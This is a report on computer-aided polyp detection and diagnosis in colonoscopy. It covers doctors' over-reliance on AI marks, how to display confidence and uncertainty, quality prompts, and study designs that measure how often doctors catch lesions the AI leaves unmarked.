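Search errors could therefore be more common in colonoscopy. Introzzi and colleagues note that people can identify complex objects only in a small area around where they are looking, about 4.4 cm wide on a screen one metre away. People remember poorly where they have already looked, and they tend not to look again at a spot that seemed empty. A box from the AI can draw their eyes back to that spot, but they get no such prompt when the AI leaves a polyp unmarked.

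Colonoscopists steer the camera, so they can miss lesions in a way that doesn't occur in mammography. A colonoscopist who relies on the AI's boxes might withdraw the scope before exposing the far side of a fold. A polyp there would never appear on screen, so a test using recorded video would not count it as a lesion the AI failed to mark.

Errors of judgement could be less common in colonoscopy, though. A mammogram comes with all its marks, so a missing mark looks final. During a colonoscopy, a box may still appear, and a doctor who notices an unmarked bump can rinse it and move closer, which also gives the software a clearer image. That check takes seconds, whereas recalling a woman after a mammogram means further tests and worry for her. If most of the loss that Taib and colleagues measured came from errors of judgement, less of it may carry over to colonoscopy.

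Searching without AI first is a safeguard that works for still images but is hard to use during live detection. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers if they searched the image alone before seeing the marks, with no increase in false alarms. Similarly, in the Barrett's results, non-experts who first judged the videos alone raised their sensitivity from 69.8% to 78.0% when they added AI. Their sensitivity was 73.1% on the videos they watched with AI from the start, though these were different videos. CADe boxes appear during the first look, and by the time a doctor has finished searching alone, the camera has moved on.

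With CADx, by contrast, the doctor has already found the lesion and stopped to examine it, and so has time to form an opinion before seeing the software's. The polyp experiment also resembles real CADx use more closely than the mammography experiments resemble live CADe, although its participants could not move the camera for a better view.

Introzzi and colleagues worry more about doctors relying on CADe too little than too much. A doctor who still searches the whole picture as if the software were off frees no attention for steering the scope. Leaving part of the search to the software would allow the trade that van de Sande and colleagues call skill reallocation, but the doctor would miss more of the lesions the software doesn't mark.

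Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 visible lesions and doctors accept 95% of its correct boxes, as in the invented example at the start. If their catch rate on the other ten fell from 71% to 39%, as it did for the mammogram readers, they would miss about three more lesions. To make up for that, better steering would have to bring roughly four extra lesions into view. If doctors relied less on the boxes, they would miss fewer of the unmarked lesions, but they would probably also have less attention left for steering.

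## How a live assistant can show uncertainty

Most computer-aided detection (CADe) software shows the doctor either a box or nothing. The box looks the same whether the software's score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it, and when there is no box, the doctor can't tell how well the software could analyse the tissue. Showing more of this information could help doctors decide which boxes to doubt and when to search harder even though no box has appeared, but it would also give them more to read while steering the scope, rinsing and examining the tissue.

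### What the screen shows now

NICE's *Information about the technologies* lists ten AI products relevant to Britain's health service. All ten detect polyps, and four also offer a diagnosis. *Toward a Human-Centered AI-assisted Colonoscopy System in Australia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how several commercial products mark a suspected polyp.

| Product | What appears |
|---|---|
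| GI Genius, AI4GI | A box around the polyp |
| EndoBRAIN | A sound, and yellow highlights in the corners of the picture |
| CAD EYE | A box, a circle, or a separate small map of the polyp's position |

EndoBRAIN's highlights don't cover the tissue, but the doctor then has to find the polyp. Diagnosis software usually puts a short text label beside the video, such as "hyperplastic" or "neoplastic". GI Genius's diagnosis software can also withhold an answer by showing "no prediction", as it did in the polyp experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. A detection display has no equivalent, because an unmarked screen already means "no polyp found".

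### What an empty screen can mean

When no box appears, the software may have analysed a clear picture of normal tissue, and the doctor can carry on searching as usual. But the picture may have been too blurred, dark or dirty to analyse, in which case the doctor should clean the area and look again. A clear picture may also contain a lesion that only the doctor's own search can find, because lesions of that kind, such as flat serrated ones, were rare in the training images.

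Software can measure blur and darkness directly from the image. Unfamiliar lesions are much harder to flag because the network may give them the same low score as healthy bowel wall.

Telling doctors that an area looks clear could lead them to miss more cancers. *The message matters*, from Melina Kunar's laboratory at the University of Warwick, describes four experiments in which 152 people without medical training searched mammograms for cancer. A tenth of the images contained one. The software put its messages beside the images rather than marking the images themselves, and the messages were wrong about a third of the time. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software flagged a possible cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, and those not flagged were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message.

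Changing the message from "Cancer Present" to "Cancer Likely" narrowed the gap between misses on flagged and unflagged cancers, but it did not reduce misses overall. Participants missed the fewest cancers when a definite message appeared only on suspicious images. In its report on the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) advises radiologists to keep searching fully and not to treat the absence of a prompt as a negative result.

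### What a confidence score means

Calibration is how closely the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the software shows "90%" beside each of 100 boxes. If 90 of the boxes contain a polyp, the software is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and a doctor who believes the number will trust the boxes too much.

Software can be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of suspicious-looking spots were polyps, software that showed "5%" on every spot would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the doctor tell which ones were polyps.

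The raw score from a neural network is a number between 0 and 1, so it looks like a probability, but it often isn't one. Training rewards the network for pushing scores towards 1 for polyps and towards 0 for everything else, which can leave it with extreme scores even on doubtful images. The mix of training images matters too. If polyps were more common in training than they are in practice, the scores will be too high. The correction is:

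**true odds of a polyp = odds implied by the score × (polyps per lookalike in practice ÷ polyps per lookalike in training)**

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of polyps and lookalikes, such as folds and bubbles, and was well calibrated on them. A score of 0.9 then implied odds of 9 to 1. If real colonoscopies contain nine lookalikes for every polyp, the true odds are 9 × 1/9, or 1 to 1. The doctor should read "90%" as 50%. (This assumes that the polyps and lookalikes themselves look the same as in training.)

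Developers can correct the confidence scores by running the software on examinations with known results and counting how often it was right at each score. The correction may fail in a hospital with different endoscopes, different patients or dirtier bowels.

Scores also change from frame to frame as the camera moves and the light shifts. If the threshold is 0.5 and a polyp scores 0.53, 0.48 and 0.51 in successive frames, its box appears, disappears and reappears, although the tissue hasn't changed. A percentage updated every frame would change too quickly to read. Averaging scores over several frames steadies the display but delays it.

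Averaging the score across frames doesn't make it more trustworthy if every frame contains the same mistake. Fifty frames of one bubble are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, so software that raised its confidence score with each matching frame would end up giving the bubble a very high score.

### Estimating doubt and withholding an answer

One way to estimate uncertainty is to analyse the same frame several times with small changes and measure how much the results vary. The changes can be to the image, such as rotating it, or to the network, such as switching off random parts of it. Another way is to compare the results of several networks. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) does this for software that outlines polyps. The comparison doesn't need a labelled correct answer, so it can be made during live use. But networks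 trained on similar images can all make the same mistake, such as classifying a flat lesion as normal tissue.

In conformal prediction, developers use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps a chosen kind of error below a set limit, on average, in new images of the same kind. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses it to limit false positives. For CADe, a guarantee about false alarms could leave more polyps unmarked, because a stricter threshold removes correct boxes as well as false ones.

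Repeated analysis also takes time. At GI Genius's speed, ten analyses in a row would take about 100 milliseconds, during which five more frames would arrive. Developers could run the analyses in parallel or only on some frames. Delay matters less for computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), because the doctor has already stopped at the polyp.

CADx is also where researchers have tested these methods most directly on polyps. *Colon Polyps Detection from Colonoscopy Images Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 study by Carneiro and colleagues, who used 940 polyp images to develop a classifier that accounted for both calibration and uncertainty. They reported state-of-the-art accuracy and calibration.

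Software can abstain, giving no answer when its uncertainty is high. *Artificial intelligence for characterization of diminutive colorectal polyps* (van der Zander, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) tested this on polyps of 5 mm or less.

| Polyps included | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 41 | 10 | 80.4% |
| The 37 with a confident diagnosis | 33 | 4 | 89.2% |
| The 14 without one | 8 | 6 | 57% |

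Abstaining would have spared the doctor six of the ten wrong diagnoses, but it would also have withheld eight correct ones. It helps if the doctor, working alone, would diagnose more than 57% of those 14 polyps correctly. The expert endoscopist in the study, who was 93.6% accurate overall without AI, probably would have. A beginner might not, since polyps that are hard for software to classify can be hard for people too.

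GI Genius gave unclear outputs less often in the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, about 14% of the time compared with 27% (14 of 51) here. The 14% is an estimate based on its accuracy with and without those outputs.

### How doctors use a confidence score

*Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024) tested whether a calibrated score helps doctors decide when to follow CADx software. Twenty-three endoscopists diagnosed 60 polyps, first alone and then with the software's prediction. Sometimes the prediction came with a score from 0 (benign) to 100 (premalignant). Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6% with the software. The doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the software's in 501 cases.

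| When doctor and software disagreed | Software correct | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switched to the software's diagnosis | 142 | 41 |
| Doctor kept the original diagnosis | 216 | 102 |

(The four counts follow from the published totals if doctors changed their minds only when they disagreed with the software.)

Doctors rejected correct advice about five times as often as they followed wrong advice. Showing them the score made them even less likely to follow the software, except when the score was above 60. Since the software was right in 71% of the disagreements, extra scepticism would help only if doctors applied it to the incorrect predictions.

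The scale may partly explain this, because a confident prediction that a polyp is benign gets a score near 0, which a doctor could easily misread as low confidence. Scores above 60 suggest a premalignant polyp, so doctors may have followed those predictions out of caution rather than because of the stated confidence. A label such as "benign, 95% sure" would at least separate the diagnosis from the confidence.

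Doctors also followed the software less when they had to use it than when it was optional. People who choose to consult an adviser may be more open to changing their minds, or may consult it mainly when they are unsure.

### Choosing what to display

A confidence score on a box can help a doctor judge that box, but it doesn't help with polyps the assistant hasn't boxed. Other additions to the display address different errors, and the evidence for them varies.

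| Option | Error it could reduce | Evidence | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded boxes | Trusting weak boxes or dismissing strong ones | Argument; doctors have used a score for diagnosis, not detection | Reading the grade, and more boxes if the threshold falls |
| Warning before the examination | Trusting boxes too much | Detection experiments with untrained people | Almost none |
| Delayed boxes | Waiting for a box instead of searching | Argument | Little, unless the camera has to go back |
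| Second look | Letting boxes sway the first search | Detection experiments with still images | A repeat inspection |
| Warning about speed or blur | Missing polyps that pass too quickly or unclearly | Randomised trials in patients | Slower withdrawal, extra alerts |
| Map of unseen wall | Missing polyps that never appear on screen | Trials of related systems, mostly measuring inspection quality | Going back to missed areas |

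Designers have little evidence even about what shape the marker should be. For *Designing Visual Markers for Continuous Artificial Intelligence Support* (2020), van Berkel, Ahmad and colleagues drew seven markers on video from real patients and asked 36 clinical staff about them in an online survey. Chen and colleagues report that staff preferred a wide blue circle, but note that the survey did not include a position map like CAD EYE's. Van Berkel and colleagues then used a circle in their game-controller experiment. They point out that little information fits over a live picture that the doctor has to keep watching.

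The survey measured preference, so it can't show which marker helps doctors find the most polyps or draws the least attention away from the rest of the screen. Many people in the field may not have thought much about the question. Chen and colleagues interviewed three gastroenterologists and talked to companies, and both groups were mainly interested in the software's accuracy.

Graded boxes would show confidence by how they are drawn, for example with a solid line for a high score and a faint one for a low score. They could also leave fewer polyps unmarked, because developers could lower the threshold and draw the additional boxes faintly. Papachrysos and colleagues tested two Olympus settings in their benchmark. If the looser setting marked everything the stricter one did, a graded display combining them would give about 92 of 100 polyps a solid box and seven a faint one, leaving one unmarked.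 But faint boxes would also appear on about 4% of normal frames, in addition to the solid boxes on 1.7%.

Doctors might learn to ignore faint boxes, which would be a serious problem if the software is least sure about flat and partly hidden lesions. A doctor who dismissed all seven faint boxes could do worse than one who searched those areas without any boxes, because the display would have marked the lesions as unlikely.

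### Warning doctors that the software misses lesions

Kunar's laboratory also tested whether people rely less on software after a warning. In each of three experiments, about 40 people without medical training searched mammograms marked with boxes that were often wrong. Half first read that the boxes were very helpful, and the other half read a warning.

A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. In the second experiment, a stronger warning told participants that the boxes were often incorrect and that they should ignore them. They then missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, without missing more of the correctly marked cancers. But the warning did not significantly change how many cancers they missed on images with no box, which are the closest match to an unmarked polyp during colonoscopy.

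Half the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the laboratory repeated it with cancers in only 10% of images, the strong warning no longer reduced misses, though it still reduced false alarms. The second result is probably more relevant to colonoscopy, because a polyp is on the screen for only a small part of most procedures.

The comparison may also overstate the warning's effect. The other participants had read instructions to use the boxes and praise for them, and some of the difference could have come from the praise increasing their trust. A hospital is also unlikely to buy software and then tell doctors to ignore it. Advice about particular weaknesses, such as flat lesions or a poorly cleaned bowel, would be more practical and would tell doctors where to search harder. Introzzi and colleagues recommend training of this kind, but the Warwick experiments tested only general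 warnings.

### Searching first, then seeing the boxes

In the Würzburg experiment, GI Genius usually boxed polyps well before participants responded. Delaying the boxes by two seconds would let doctors find some of the polyps first.

The software could also avoid most false alarms by drawing a box only after it has marked the same place continuously for two seconds. Hardly any of the false alarms in the recordings from Costa Rica lasted that long. But this rule would also hide many correct boxes, because boxes on real polyps flicker. The delay would do the most harm to doctors who withdraw the scope quickly, who most need the help, because they could pass a polyp before its box appeared.

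A second-look mode hides every box until the doctor has finished searching. The Warwick laboratory tested this on mammograms with 20 participants. They missed 21% of cancers when they searched alone first and 29% when the boxes were there from the start. The benefit came from images with a box in the wrong place. Searching first made no significant difference on images with a cancer and no box, and it led participants to miss more of the correctly boxed cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

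Making the second look optional worked less well. In a related experiment, participants asked to see the boxes on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate fell from 30% to 17%.

Another option is for the software to show its assessment only for areas the person has already selected. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports an experiment in which 31 students saw the software's assessment as text after selecting an area. This helped slightly when targets were rare, and the software's misses did not affect the students' performance. The design avoids the false reassurance of an empty screen, since nobody expects a prompt while searching. But it can't draw attention to something the person has overlooked, which is the main purpose of CADe.

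Knowing that boxes will appear later may also make the first search less thorough. In an eye-tracking experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues found that people looked at less of the image before seeing the software's marks than when they had no software.

Inspecting the whole bowel a second time during a colonoscopy would add at least six minutes at the recommended minimum pace. Repeating only the sections where polyps are hardest to see would take less time. Doctors would also need to keep the picture steady or return to the same place, because a box is of little use once the tissue it marks has left the screen.

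### Warnings about speed, blur and unseen wall

Prompts about the quality of the inspection don't depend on the software recognising a lesion. A warning that the camera is moving too fast applies equally to polyps the software would mark and those it wouldn't. As with the gaze-guidance tone, the doctor still has to search for the polyps.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Colonoscopy* describes nine reports of clinical trials of live AI. In four of them, the AI gave feedback on the quality of the examination. The earliest, from 2012, used software called EMIS, which measured the time with a clear view, the amount of stool and a "spiral score" that reflects how thoroughly the camera inspects around the bowel wall. The doctor saw only the spiral score. According to the review, all the systems improved either the quality of the examination or polyp detection.

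ENDOANGEL, a Chinese system, can monitor withdrawal speed and mark polyps. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested the two functions together in a randomised trial of 1,293 patients (*A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, 2024). Experts reviewed the recordings and counted the polyps that appeared on screen.

| | With ENDOANGEL | Without |
|---|---|---|
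| Patients | 643 | 650 |
| Polyps visible in the recordings | 1,011 | 1,110 |
| Visible polyps that doctors found | 859 (85.0%) | 800 (72.1%) |
| Patients with any polyp found | 52.6% | 51.2% |
| Average withdrawal time | 430 seconds | 421 seconds |

Doctors found a larger share of the visible polyps with ENDOANGEL, but speed monitoring probably wasn't the reason. Withdrawal took only nine seconds longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The recordings also showed fewer polyps per patient (1.57 compared with 1.71), when they should have shown more if doctors had exposed more of the bowel wall. The boxes are a more likely explanation, but they also created work because every patient without a polyp had at least one false alarm.

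Other trials give better evidence for the quality prompts themselves. In 2020, Gong and colleagues reported a 704-patient trial of a version of ENDOANGEL that monitored speed and warned when the camera had slipped past a stretch of bowel, but did not mark polyps. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 16% with it and 8% without it. In 2022, Yao and colleagues published a four-group trial of 1,076 patients that separated quality monitoring from polyp marking.

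| Prompts in the four-group trial | ADR |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% |
| Polyp boxes only | 21.3% |
| Quality prompts only | 24.5% |
| Both | 30.6% |

Quality prompts raised detection at least as much as boxes did, and using both raised it most. That fits the idea that they address different errors, since a box can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows. But the adenoma detection rates without prompts in both trials were far below the recommended minimum of 25%. Doctors who already withdraw the scope slowly and inspect behind folds would have less to gain.

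WISENSE, a related system for examining the stomach, tracks which areas the doctor has seen. In a 2019 trial, Wu and colleagues found that doctors left 5.9% of the required areas unseen with it and 22.5% without it. The stomach has recognisable landmarks that software can identify, but one stretch of colon looks much like the next, so the coverage software of Freedman and colleagues has to estimate the shape of the bowel from the video. A coverage map would be most useful if it showed the missed area while the camera was still close, because going back takes time and may be uncomfortable for the patient.

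Every warning also competes with the boxes for the doctor's attention. Software that alerted the doctor at every blurred frame would interrupt constantly, since the view blurs whenever the doctor rinses the wall or turns a corner. The software could instead wait until the view had been poor for several seconds, or until the camera moved on from an area it had not shown clearly. The gastroenterologists interviewed by Chen and colleagues wanted AI to audit withdrawal time and bowel cleanliness as well as find polyps. Much of that feedback could wait until after the examination to avoid distracting the doctor, but it would then come too late to help that patient.

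## How to test whether doctors still catch what the AI misses

To learn whether AI makes doctors overlook lesions, researchers need to measure how often doctors catch lesions the AI fails to mark, both when they work with the AI and when they know that no boxes will appear on the screen. The doctors and the lesions need to be the same in both conditions. The large colonoscopy trials measured neither rate.

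The lesions have to be the same with and without the AI, because the ones it misses are often hard for people to see too. A catch rate of 45% with the AI on is a loss only if the same doctors catch more of those lesions with it off. The doctors also have to know when the AI is off, because someone who thinks it is running may still wait for it to draw a box around a lesion.

### Why the adenoma detection rate is too blunt

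This example assumes an average of 0.5 adenomas appear on the screen in each colonoscopy and the software leaves 5% of them unmarked. Both assumptions are plausible. The Polish doctors found 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy before they had AI, and the products that Papachrysos and colleagues tested left between 1.3% and 15.1% of polyps unmarked.

With these inputs, one unmarked adenoma appears in every 40 colonoscopies. If doctors' catch rate for these adenomas fell from 60% to 45%, they would miss one more in about every 270 colonoscopies, and the adenoma detection rate (ADR) would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points. If the ADR was about 40%, a trial would need roughly 270,000 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. Even the VA study, with 334,000 colonoscopies in total, was too small. The gain from the boxes would also hide the fall, as in the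 invented example at the start.

### Poorer discrimination or a higher threshold

A doctor's catch rate can fall because the doctor has become worse at telling lesions from normal tissue, or because the doctor now wants more evidence before calling something a lesion. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false calls, in which the doctor takes normal tissue for a lesion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe its two measures. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) is how reluctant the person is to say that a target is there. The standard formulas are:

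**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-call rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-call rate)]**

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

| Invented example | Unmarked lesions called | Normal clips called | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| With AI, higher threshold | 45% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.89 |
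| With AI, poorer discrimination | 45% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The catch rate drops to 45% in both AI rows, but the remedy would differ. Doctors whose threshold has risen could deliberately check more borderline tissue and accept some extra false calls. If doctors have become worse at telling lesions from normal tissue, calling more things lesions would mostly add false calls. The British mammogram readers missed more unmarked cancers with AI but also cleared more healthy women, which looks more like the higher-threshold row.

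These measures can't fully separate judgement from search. A doctor who inspects less of the screen will flag fewer lesions and fewer harmless bumps, which can look like a higher threshold for flagging something. Caruso and colleagues describe a model that treats when to stop searching and how much evidence to require as separate decisions. Eye-tracking would help because it can show whether the doctor looked at a lesion before missing it.

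### A video test, step by step

A test on recorded video could measure the catch rate directly.

1. Collect recordings of withdrawals that show lesions with a laboratory diagnosis. Some should be lesions that the original doctor missed and someone found later, because a test made only of lesions that were spotted the first time would be too easy.
2. Run the AI on the recordings and note which lesions it leaves unmarked. If there are too few, researchers can delete the boxes from some marked lesions, but they should report those results separately, since lesions that the AI recognises are probably easier for people as well.
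3. Add clips of normal bowel, including some with the AI's usual false alarms. Without normal clips there is no false-call rate.
4. Keep lesions, and the AI's misses, about as rare as they are in practice.
5. Recruit doctors who have used the software for months. Tell them truthfully whether it is on, but not which clips matter or that the study is about unmarked lesions.
6. Shuffle the clips. Half the doctors watch with AI first and half without, with several weeks between sessions so that they forget what they saw.
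7. Ask the doctors to click on anything they would examine more closely. A click somewhere else in the picture doesn't count as a catch.
8. Compare the catch rates on unmarked lesions between the two sessions, along with the false calls.

In a clip with an unmarked lesion and no false alarm, the doctor sees the same picture in both sessions, so any consistent difference in the catch rate must come from expecting the AI's help or from the boxes in earlier clips.

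Doctors should not learn during the test whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which people who got feedback after every answer became more reluctant to report rare targets, while those without feedback did not. Colonoscopists rarely find out about their misses, so a test without feedback also better matches their working conditions.

The hardest part is making lesions and AI misses occur at realistic rates. If the AI leaves 5% of lesions unmarked, a test with ten unmarked lesions needs 200 lesions in total. If one clip in five contains a lesion, the test needs 1,000 clips. At 15 seconds each, they would take more than four hours to watch, and every doctor would have to watch them twice.

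People search better when targets are common, so a test with more lesions than doctors normally see would give too high a catch rate, though the comparison between the two sessions might still be fair. In an artificial baggage-screening task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. According to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer that they found when 50% did. Making only the AI's misses more common could lead doctors to distrust it, which would hide the effect the test is meant to measure.

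AI could make doctors search less well simply by leaving them fewer adenomas to find. With the inputs above, a doctor working without AI has one adenoma to find in every two colonoscopies, while a doctor who leaves the marked adenomas to the software has one to find in every 40.

Like the earlier video experiments, the test can't show whether doctors who rely on AI look behind fewer folds, because nobody is steering the colonoscope.

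### How many lesions a study needs

The usual formula for comparing two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

**readings per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For a fall from 60% to 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 readings in each condition. A reading is one doctor's attempt to spot one unmarked lesion, so ten doctors could provide 170 readings by each watching 17 such lesions in each condition.

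The 170 readings are a minimum, because readings by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. A standard correction multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of readings per doctor and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 17 readings each and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.8, and the study needs 306 readings from 18 doctors. Testing the same doctors on the same lesions in both conditions partly offsets this increase, since differences in skill largely cancel out. Thirty-four doctors watching five lesions would also give 170 readings, but with so few lesions the result might not hold for others.

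In live practice, researchers have to wait for unmarked lesions to turn up, and each one normally gives only one reading. If there are 0.5 visible adenomas per colonoscopy and the AI leaves 5% of them unmarked, each group needs 6,800 colonoscopies to reach 170 unmarked adenomas. The table shows how this number changes under different assumptions. Every row assumes 0.5 visible adenomas per colonoscopy, and none adjusts for repeated readings by the same doctor.

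| Assumed fall in catch rate | Assumed share unmarked | Unmarked adenomas per group | Colonoscopies per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 5% | 170 | 6,800 |
| 60% to 45% | 1.3% | 170 | 26,000 |
| 60% to 45% | 15.1% | 170 | 2,300 |
| 60% to 50% | 5% | 385 | 15,400 |
| 71% to 39%, as in the mammogram readers | 5% | 34 | 1,400 |

The better the software, the harder it is to measure what doctors do when it fails. These numbers are also based on the assumption that researchers eventually identify every unmarked adenoma that appeared on the screen, including those the doctor missed.

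### Designs for live practice

| Design | What it can detect | Main biases | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem examinations | Lesions missed the first time, including some that were never on screen | The second examination misses lesions too, and doctors may search harder when they know it is coming | Every patient has a longer procedure |
| Blinded review of recordings | Visible lesions that the doctor passed over | Reviewers also miss lesions, and have no tissue to send to a laboratory | Privacy, and a duty to call a patient back if reviewers see something dangerous |
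| AI-off days, with a baseline from before exposure | A change in unaided detection | Patients, workload and season may change as well | Some patients go without AI |
| Comparison centres | A change beyond the general trend | Centres differ in their doctors and patients | Some centres get AI later |
| Randomised crossover, in which each doctor alternates between AI and no AI | The effect of AI on the same doctor's work | Habits from AI periods may carry over | Chance decides which patients get AI |

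With any of these designs, researchers can measure how often doctors catch unmarked lesions only if they also record what the software marked. In examinations without AI prompts, the software should still run out of the doctor's sight, so that researchers can later identify which lesions it would have left unmarked.

Even then, how the doctor steers the scope affects which lesions count as unmarked. A doctor who notices an unmarked bump and moves closer may give the software a better view, so that it draws a box. If researchers then classify the lesion as marked, the doctor's catch isn't counted, while unmarked lesions that the doctor passed by still count as misses. Researchers could instead count a lesion as marked only if the software boxed it before the doctor reacted, and apply the same rule to both groups. This is imperfect, because doctors who wait for boxes react later and give the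 software more time. The video test avoids the problem because everyone sees the same footage.

Tandem trials have so far counted all misses together, but researchers could check the recording of the first examination to see why the doctor missed each lesion found in the second. The obstacle is the small number of lesions that the AI leaves unmarked. Doctors found 493 adenomas in the whole trial by Wallace and colleagues. If the AI left 5% of them unmarked, there would be about 25 across both groups, far fewer than the 340 needed according to the calculation above.

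Reviewing recordings can cover many more patients. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that analysed nearly 18,600 recorded colonoscopies by 55 doctors over 11 months, more than the 13,600 needed for two groups of 6,800. The software measured withdrawal time and the number of polyps removed, among other things. The announcement gives no figure for missed lesions, and expert reviewers would still have to find those. At eight minutes of withdrawal each, 13,600 recordings would take one reviewer about 1,800 hours. Another detection program could pick out suspicious stretches for reviewers to check, but lesions that it and the live AI both miss would not be counted.

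Reviewers should not know whether the doctor had AI, so someone has to remove the AI's boxes from the recordings. The recordings should also stop before forceps appear, because forceps show where the doctor found something.

Days with the AI switched off measure deskilling, but they don't measure how many unmarked lesions doctors miss while the software is running. The baseline has to be measured before doctors first use the software, because a later one could already include the loss of skill. A baseline alone can't rule out the effects of other changes over time, which was a problem in Poland and Norway. Comparison centres would help, particularly if the centres that get the software first are chosen at random, as they were at the VA.

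A randomised crossover accounts for differences between doctors and changes over time. Its main weakness, which Budzyń and colleagues raised about trials, is that using AI may also worsen the same doctors' unaided results. This is a reason to add a baseline from before the doctors used AI here too. A crossover with hidden AI and blinded review of the recordings comes closest to measuring the catch rate in real patients.

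Leaving AI off for some patients is easy to defend as long as expert panels disagree about whether to use it. It would be harder to defend if a trial showed that AI prevents cancer.

### What airports do

Airports already test people on rare targets while they work. In threat image projection, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and learn at once whether the threat was fake. Many countries require the method, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

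*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 728 screeners at one European airport and almost 1.2 million fake threats over four years. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. To check whether screeners' scores on these reflected real performance, the researchers compared them with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real ones.

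Screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, though, perhaps because some fakes are too easy to spot. Buser and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or time periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

Scoring individuals reliably also takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Reaching 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 fake threats per screener. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 on average. The number needed rose over the four years because screeners' scores improved and clustered near the maximum.

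For colonoscopy, this suggests that nobody can measure a single doctor's catch rate from routine work. If the AI leaves one adenoma unmarked per 40 colonoscopies, a doctor would need 4,000 colonoscopies to encounter 100 of them, which would take ten years at 400 a year. The figure of 100 is only a rough guide here, because reliability depends on how much the people being measured differ from one another. A hospital could instead estimate a rate for its doctors as a group, or test individuals on video.

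The airport system could not report proper false-call rates, because screeners also reject bags for harmless reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore could not tell screeners who were better at spotting threats from those who just rejected more bags. A video test avoids this problem because its normal clips can be used to measure how often doctors report something that isn't there.

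Inserted targets may also improve the search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and showed them afterwards where it was. False calls stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. A doctor who practised on round, obvious polyps might therefore get no better at finding flat ones.

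Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

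If inserted targets do make people more alert, they also change what the test measures. Doctors who expect test lesions may have a higher catch rate than doctors who don't.

Adding fake polyps to a live colonoscopy would be much harder to justify than adding fake guns to a picture of a suitcase, because the doctor steers by the live image and might stop to rinse or reach for the forceps. A milder option would be for the software to withhold its box on a small random share of real polyps, then show it as soon as the doctor reacts or starts to move on. Patients would have to consent, and the doctor could still miss a polyp if the camera moved past it quickly. The method would also test doctors only on polyps that the AI can recognise.

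### What the rules and the European curriculum require

EU law, US regulation and European professional guidance all address overreliance on AI, but none requires measuring how often doctors catch lesions the AI fails to mark.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to keep in mind that users tend to rely on such a system's output automatically or too much, a tendency the law calls automation bias. The article does not set a test of whether they catch the system's errors. Its wording about relying on output also fits cases where the AI draws a box in the wrong place better than cases where it fails to mark a lesion.

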